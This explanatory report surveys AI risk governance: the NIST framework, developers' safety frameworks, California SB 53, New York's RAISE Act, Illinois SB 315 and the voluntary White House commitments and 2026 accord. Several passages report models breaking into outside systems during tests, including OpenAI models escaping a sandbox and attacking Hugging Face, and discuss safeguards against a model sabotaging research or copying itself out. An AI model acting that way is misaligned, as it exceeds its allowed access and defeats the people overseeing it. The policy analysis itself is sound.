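# Mandatory and voluntary safeguards in AI risk management: disclosure, external audits and incident reporting

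## From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do, judging how likely and how bad that harm is, and acting to reduce it. A risk management framework is a document that sets out the steps of this work, their order, and who is responsible for each. Until 2025, almost all AI risk management in the United States was voluntary. Agencies published guidance, companies published their own policies, and no AI law penalized a company for ignoring either. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful models, and the European Union has begun to apply its AI Act to such models. The state laws take most of their content from the voluntary documents, so this section describes those documents first.

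### The NIST framework and the developers' own

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organization that builds, buys or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. Governing means setting policies and responsibilities, such as who can stop a release and who answers for a failure. Mapping means working out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Measuring means testing and tracking the risks identified by mapping. Managing means deciding what to do about those risks, which can include not going ahead. Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and an organization repeats the cycle as the system and its uses change.

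For example, the developer of a chatbot that has learned a lot of biology would use the govern function to give a named person the authority to hold back a release. The developer would then map the risks, including the possibility that someone could ask the chatbot for help making a biological weapon. It would measure that risk by testing how much help the chatbot would give, and manage it by choosing a response, such as filtering certain answers, restricting access or not releasing the chatbot.

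The NIST framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so an organization can follow all four of its functions and still release something that most people would consider reckless. NIST deliberately left this out because the framework has to serve organizations as different as banks and hospitals, but the omission leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is too much, to the developer.

The companies at the frontier of AI development then wrote narrower documents, usually called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks cover a few very large dangers, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, and leave out most of the risks that worry a bank or a hospital. They also attempt what NIST declined to do, which is to name a capability threshold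 in advance and state which safeguards must be in place before the developer releases a model that has reached it. One such threshold is that a model could substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon. The developer still chooses the threshold and may change it.

### Four degrees of obligation

Safeguards can carry four degrees of obligation: a voluntary promise, a duty to disclose one's practices, a duty to follow the practices one has disclosed, and a duty to meet a standard set by others. The common division into voluntary and mandatory is too coarse here because it groups the last three together, even though a law can make a developer publish something without making it do anything else. For example, a developer might promise to test its models for help with biological weapons, or the law might require it to disclose what testing it does, to run the tests it has described,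 or to meet a testing standard set by others.

A developer's promise to test its systems before every release is a voluntary commitment if no law requires the testing. The developer chooses the test, judges the result and can stop testing whenever it likes. In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to test their systems internally and externally. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted at the time that a company would face no punishment for failing to follow through. A public commitment still gives employees, journalists and customers something to hold the company to.

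California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer still chooses the test. It could ask the model a few hundred written questions about laboratory technique, hire biologists to try to coax a usable plan out of it, or run a trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who have only a search engine. These tests differ enormously in cost and in what they can show, but the statute doesn't rank them. Disclosure lets outsiders learn something about the developer's choice and criticize a weak one. The developer must also explain how it approaches using third parties, but it could apparently use none and say so.

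In the same statute, the California Legislature also required large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. If the framework promises the trial with novices before every release and the developer skips it to meet a launch date, the developer has broken the law, even though no law required it to promise the trial. This could reward vagueness, because committing to a specific trial carries much more legal risk than committing to appropriate biological testing. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The legislature limited the room for evasion by requiring the framework to cover ten listed topics, including capability thresholds, and by prohibiting developers from making materially false or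 misleading statements about their compliance.

When a company has a duty to meet an external standard, someone outside the company decides what is enough. A regulator could require the trial with novices, set the number of participants, and forbid release if the group with the model did better by more than a given margin. No law or agreement in the table below goes that far on biological weapons, but the EU AI Act comes closest. It requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, to evaluate the model with standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art and to mitigate the risks, regardless of the company's own policy.

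New York nearly adopted an outside standard too. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. One clause barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the clause and follows California's approach.

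When American states impose outside standards, these mostly concern procedure, such as how quickly a developer must report an incident or, in Illinois, how independent its auditor must be. A single statute therefore usually mixes several degrees of obligation. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves the developer nearly free to decide how to test for biological weapons risks.

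### Which developers the state laws cover

All three states define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computational operations. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 20,000 such chips would need about 58 days. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has started to. California and New York also count the computation a company intends to use, so a company can be covered before its training run finishes.

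A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only these developers have the heavier duties, which include the safety framework and the risk summaries in the transparency report. A smaller frontier developer must still report serious incidents and publish a basic transparency report covering items such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a well-funded startup could spend billions on training before it had much revenue, and it would then have only the lighter duties, however capable its model.

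A more pressing problem is that the computing threshold can miss very capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a later clarification confirmed that this figure includes training after the first stage, which the states also count. Training one model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the framework, the transparency report and the incident report all concern its frontier models, so a very capable model below the threshold can fall outside all three.

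California's lawmakers expected the computation threshold to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A computation threshold meets the first criterion fairly well, which is much of its appeal over a test of the finished model's capabilities. Changing the threshold requires a new law. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

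### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The duties also depend on the kind of harm in question. In SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The harm must also come about by one of three routes:

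1. The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Under this definition, a model that only repeats textbook material adds no catastrophic risk, so a useful biological weapons test has to compare what people can do with the model against what they can do without it. The trial with novices and a search engine makes this comparison, while a written quiz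 measures only the model's knowledge.

This narrow definition excludes discrimination, fraud against individuals and harm to chatbot users one at a time, however many people they affect in total. The routes also differ oddly in how they treat human misuse. Helping a person make a weapon counts, but a cyberattack seems to fall outside the second route if a criminal gang uses a model as a tool and directs each step, because the attack then has human oversight.

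The bill amending New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets a threshold of "more than fifty people", with the same $1 billion, the same three routes and no minimum training cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version conforms to California's on which models are covered. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead give New York a threshold of 100 people and an additional requirement of more than $100 million in computing costs, but both figures come from the act as the legislature first passed it.

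New York also differs from California in exempting accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's wording is only "describes". The New York State Senate gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and to consider further reporting requirements. That power could eventually move New York somewhat closer to standards set by others.

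### The instruments and their dates

Longterm Wiki, summarizing a White House fact sheet from September 2023, describes that year's voluntary commitments as interim measures pending formal regulation. Congress passed no such regulation for frontier models, and the states acted first. In the findings that open SB 53, California's lawmakers noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them provided reporting that was "consistent and sufficient". The lawmakers therefore made the existing practice compulsory, and New York and Illinois copied the California law closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the outcome a de facto national standard, since developers operate their models in these states as well as everywhere else.

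The federal government has kept to voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose terms include an outside auditor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to codify the measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the first deadlines, which are also voluntary.

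| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Safety framework | Audit | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 21, 2023 (seven companies); September 12, 2023 (eight more) | Voluntary | No | No compliance audit; a promise of internal and external testing | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force August 1, 2024; these duties apply from August 2, 2025 | Binding | Not by name; providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice includes a framework | No yearly compliance audit; model evaluation is compulsory | Yes |
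| California SB 53 | Signature September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | Binding | Yes | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026; in force January 1, 2027 | Binding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature July 6, 2026; in force January 1, 2027 | Binding | Yes, from January 1, 2028 | Yes, yearly, from January 1, 2028 | Yes, from January 1, 2027 |
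| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | No published framework; a promise of internal controls | A promise to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | No |

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a company did what its framework or the law requires, while a model evaluation tests the model. The EU requires model evaluations, and Illinois requires compliance audits. A developer could pass one and fail the other. The biological weapons test is a model evaluation. An auditor in Illinois would check whether the developer ran the test it had promised, but that would not show whether the test was any good.

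The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. Law firms' summaries disagree on the dates. Wilson Sonsini's matches the statute, but Davis Wright Tremaine's main description puts "beginning January 1, 2028" before a list that also includes transparency and incident reports, so a reader would conclude that those start in 2028 too.

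From January 2027, a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarize the risk assessments made under its framework, but Illinois does not require it to have a framework until a year later. This gap may matter little in practice, since a developer of that size will almost certainly need a framework under California's law already, and under New York's from the same day in January 2027.

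## What companies did when safeguards were voluntary

Developers had promised much of what the state laws require well before those laws took effect, so there is a record of how they behaved when these safeguards were voluntary. Companies often kept promises that were easy or useful for them to keep, but several have since weakened a much more demanding promise to stop if a model became too dangerous.

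### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about managing risks with each other and with governments. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, prioritize research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.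 Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

None of these promises came with a test of whether a company had kept it, so Wang, Huang and colleagues wrote one for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text the companies had signed. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. The team then searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the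 commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The results for single indicators tell more than the averages do:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
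|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Adversarial testing that covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| A program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, information it also used to sell them. Far fewer had any evidence of acting on promises that cost money or showed outsiders the company's problems.

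Security for model weights averaged 17%, the lowest of any commitment, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but that can't be right. None of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators, which caps the average at about 21%.) The 17% average is probably the least reliable figure in the study as a measure of conduct, because it mostly reflects how little an outsider could check. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Companies have a strong interest in preventing the theft of models that were very expensive to train, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail.

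The scoring could also err in a company's favor. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of these companies got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for fairly small steps. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection organizations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

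A more basic problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signers' existing business better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company was already doing more than the effect of its promise, and the 53% average should not be read as the share of safety work that the commitments produced.

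### Seoul, and the promise to pause

Companies made more specific promises in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signers, listed by Wang and colleagues, included nine of the White House group and newcomers such as xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

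Some signers never published a framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks but have all since "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some of the four made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

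The index deserves some caution. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, weighting them as they saw fit, and no company scored higher than Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights for others to adapt.

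These objections weaken the grades more than the finding about pauses, because the grades depend on the reviewers' judgment, whereas anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. A company can have good reasons for changing a pledge. The first frameworks date from 2023, when developers had little experience with dangerous capability tests, and some of their thresholds were bound to be badly drawn. But a company that makes its pause depend on what its rivals do has changed its pledge because it isn't willing to accept the disadvantages of pausing alone, not because it has learned that the danger was smaller than it thought.

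### Why competition erodes promises

Competition might lead a company to break a promise that it sincerely wanted to keep. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model that would earn $100 million. Before release, each can run a safety trial, such as the biological weapons trial with novices. The trial costs $20 million and takes time. If only one company skips it, that company reaches the market first and takes $30 million of profit from its rival.

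Each skipped trial also creates a 5% chance of an accident. An accident costs each company $500 million, whichever of them caused it, because customers and lawmakers turn against the whole industry. Each skipped trial therefore costs each company an expected $25 million. The table gives the resulting profits in millions of dollars.

| | B runs the trial | B skips the trial |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the trial** | A earns 80, B earns 80 | A earns 25, B earns 105 |
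| **A skips the trial** | A earns 105, B earns 25 | A earns 50, B earns 50 |

If B runs the trial, A earns $105 million by skipping its own and $80 million by running it. If B skips, A earns $50 million by skipping and $25 million by running the trial. A therefore earns $25 million more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn $50 million each, although each would have earned $80 million if both had run the trial. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out the harm an accident might do to other people, so the result is worse for the public than for the companies.

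A promise to run the trial changes the table only if the company would be penalized for breaking it. If customers, employees or journalists would punish a company by more than $25 million for skipping the trial, it will run it. A legal penalty could have the same effect. But people can't punish a company for a broken promise unless they find out about it, and most of the commitments that Wang and colleagues examined gave outsiders no way to find out.

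Voluntary trials are easier to sustain because companies release new models repeatedly. Suppose that A and B can see whether the other ran its trial, and that each will permanently stop running trials once the other skips one. A company that skips now gains $25 million once, then loses $30 million on every later release because both companies earn $50 million instead of $80 million. Running the trial is therefore the better choice for any company that values a profit from the next release at least 45% as much as the same profit today. An ordinary business could easily meet that condition. It is much harder to meet if executives believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will win everything, since later releases would then hardly matter. It is also harder with nine companies than with two, because one company skipping a trial can lead all the others to stop.

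A pause pledge that depends on competitors isn't necessarily cynical, since the company may intend to hold back for as long as the others do. But companies mostly can't see each other's testing, so a suspicion that one has cut corners could release all of them from their pledges at once. This is an argument for compulsory disclosure even where the law lets companies choose their own safeguards, because rivals and the public could then see which companies had skipped them.

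These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If an accident cost each company $1.2 billion, both would run the trial out of self-interest, without any promise. Competition would therefore probably lead companies to drop expensive safeguards first and keep those that are cheap or help sell the product. The voluntary record roughly fits this pattern, though missing public evidence would produce some of the same pattern.

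### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry offers a better test of voluntary safeguards, because researchers could measure what its companies did. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation worldwide. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program of safety and pollution codes that its members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of member companies with those of other chemical companies into the mid-1990s and found that members improved more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the program's reputation while doing little of what it requires.

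Companies in Responsible Care differed from those outside it, so the comparison can't establish that the program slowed its members' progress. But it is evidence against the hope that shared codes and peer pressure would be enough, even in an industry that had just seen how badly one company's accident could hurt the rest. Chemical emissions are also far easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe, which may come without warning.

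King and Lenox could study the voluntary program only because a federal law, also passed after Bhopal, required factories to report their toxic releases every year. Wang and colleagues had no comparable data for AI companies and had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the most recent voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). It followed several developers' reports of accidents in which their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's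 law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

The signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not sign.

Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

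1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
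4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people in the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

For the chatbot that knows a lot of biology, the first layer might include software that flags conversations about growing dangerous viruses. The internal team would check that the software was running and that someone read the flags. The auditor would judge whether the software caught the conversations it was supposed to catch, and the board committee would hear if it didn't. The design is sensible, and most of it is familiar from banking. It goes further than the 2023 commitments, which promised outside testing of the systems but no outside check on the company's own controls.

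Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the agreement's third layer depends on outsiders. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

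The accord had no dates. The companies agreed to deadlines on December 3, 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

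These dates are near and definite, and by February anyone should be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. It is much less clear what the auditor will do. An auditor could spend a week confirming that the monitoring software was switched on, or several months trying to get dangerous behavior past it in unreleased models. Either would seem to satisfy the accord. The order of the deadlines makes this worse, since a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards to be checked against, and it will write those standards itself.

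Auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out. Their reports go to the board committee, and press accounts of the accord and the December statement mention no duty to publish them or send them to the government, and no definition of an independent auditor. A company that missed a deadline or ignored its auditor's findings would apparently face no penalty beyond embarrassment if the news got out.

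Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state precisely what would count as fulfilling them, fit each company's business, and let the public verify the results. For instance, they suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each promise. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, at least for the steps that now have dates. It seems no better on public verification, and in one respect it is weaker, since the 2023 signers did promise to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations.

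Two of the signers, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this as a sign that he considered the job done. In practice, these views differ on whether a law would follow the accord.

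### What voluntary measures did well

The voluntary period still achieved something, partly because companies could make commitments quickly. The first seven companies' commitments took effect immediately in July 2023, while California's law took effect in January 2026, almost two and a half years later. In September 2023 the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that it was preparing an executive order. President Biden signed the order that October, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place and were most of what the United States had until California's law took effect.

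Voluntary measures also let companies try a practice before the law requires it. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would reveal that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a legislature that required a particular test would have been guessing. Lawmakers settled early on the computing threshold in the state laws, for example, and very capable models now fall below it. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures can work across countries with different legal systems and let companies focus on things other than minimizing their legal risk. The same freedom allowed four companies to weaken their pause pledges, so its value depends a good deal on whether outsiders can see what a company changed and why.

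State lawmakers then copied some of what the companies had tried. Besides the safety framework, California required a transparency report that resembles the companies' 2023 promise to publish capabilities and limitations. The part of the report about outside evaluators resembles their promise of external testing. The legislature probably would not have written these duties so quickly, nor would the industry have accepted them, if the leading companies had not already been doing much of the work. But none of the states made a pause compulsory at a fixed danger threshold, and New York dropped the clause that would have come closest. Companies therefore remain mostly free to change their promise to pause, which they found the hardest to keep.

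A standard objection to voluntary promises is that they take pressure off lawmakers. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress was already stuck on. It is too early to know whether the accord has delayed a law, and a stopgap may be better than nothing during a deadlock. The danger is greater when a law is close to passing and an agreement gives legislators an excuse to drop it.

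When the six companies signed the accord, Illinois had already passed a law requiring yearly compliance audits from January 2028. The accord could therefore give the companies, and the few firms able to audit them, about a year of practice before then. They could find out what access an auditor needs, how long an audit takes and which controls are hard to assess. But if only the companies' boards see the results, Illinois officials and the next state to write an audit law will learn very little from that year.

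## Published frameworks and risk reports

Before California settled on holding each large developer to its own safety framework, the state came close to adopting something much stricter.

### How California settled on disclosure

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, describes what SB 1047 would have done. Developers would have needed safety protocols, including a way to shut the whole system down, before they began training a frontier model. They would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required to hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have issued guidance and auditing standards.

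Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it wasn't based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then asked a group of experts to provide that evidence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

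The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, explain the reasoning. Lawmakers who act early may entrench the wrong rules, while lawmakers who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check what the companies claim, and the evidence informs later laws. (Cuéllar also helped to write the Carnegie study, so it isn't a detached assessment of the idea.)

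For example, if every large developer has to publish a summary of its tests of whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, lawmakers could compare several approaches after a few years and perhaps require the best one.

The California Report also drew on the history of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. AI developers similarly know much more about their models than anyone else, and requiring them to publish risk assessments makes that knowledge harder to hide.

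Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines in July 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the new version as turning the companies' voluntary promises into law. The legislature then narrowed the bill further to win over opponents, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and making developers' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential. These amendments removed many of the ways to verify developers' claims, so the law relies mostly on trust. It still covers only the largest models, so it answers Newsom's objection about evidence much better than his objection about scope.

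### From a company's document to a legal duty

California law requires a large developer to publish its framework on its website before it releases a new model. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and how the developer manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. The law doesn't specify what the developer must say about each topic, so a sentence such as "we decide case by case whether outside experts should test a model" would seem to cover the use of outside assessors.

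The developer must then follow the framework until it changes it. It must publish a justification within 30 days of making a change, but nobody has to approve that justification. If the framework promised a trial with novices, the developer could apparently drop the trial on Monday, release the chatbot on Tuesday and publish its justification four weeks later, although a court might hold it to the version on its website when it released the chatbot.

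The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, and can include it in the "system card" that most developers already issue. In the report, the developer must summarize its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer defines in its own framework what counts as substantial. The requirement applies only when the developer makes the model available to someone outside the company.

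For risks from models used inside the company, the developer instead sends the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Developers file these summaries through an online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. This confidentiality matters because developers use their newest models internally first. In July 2026, for example, unreleased experimental models from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face.

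The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what the developer says about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, and its compliance. Statements it made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

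| Duty in SB 53 | What it controls | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on ten topics | Disclosure only | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Comply with the framework | Conduct, as far as the developer has promised any | Everyone, as a summary in the transparency report |
| Publish and justify changes | Disclosure only | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Publish a transparency report | Disclosure only | Everyone, apart from redactions |
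| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure only | State officials |
| Make no materially false statements | What the developer says, including in voluntary documents | Not applicable |

Only the duty to comply with the framework governs what a developer does with its models, and the developer decides how much that duty requires. New York's law requires more detail in the framework. In Illinois, the developer must also publish a high-level summary of each yearly audit report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

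### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. That means, roughly, the ability to automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or to automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place.

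The argument depended on one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each capability threshold, one column describes the risk and another lists the safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column calls for protection "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. This means protection in case the model itself tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, rather than protection against hackers who use it. The column sets no other condition. The risk column, however, describes a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

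In its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was confident it had complied, because neither its tests nor its internal experts had found long-range autonomy in the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

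The Midas Project's reading is the plainer one, though OpenAI's is possible. A second table in the framework, on less mature risks, links long-range autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards, which supports OpenAI's reading. But that link applies to a High rating in any category, including biology. If autonomy were always necessary, there would be little reason to list misalignment safeguards separately under cybersecurity and nowhere else. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also says that High cyber capability triggers these safeguards, but qualifies this with "probably".

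If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

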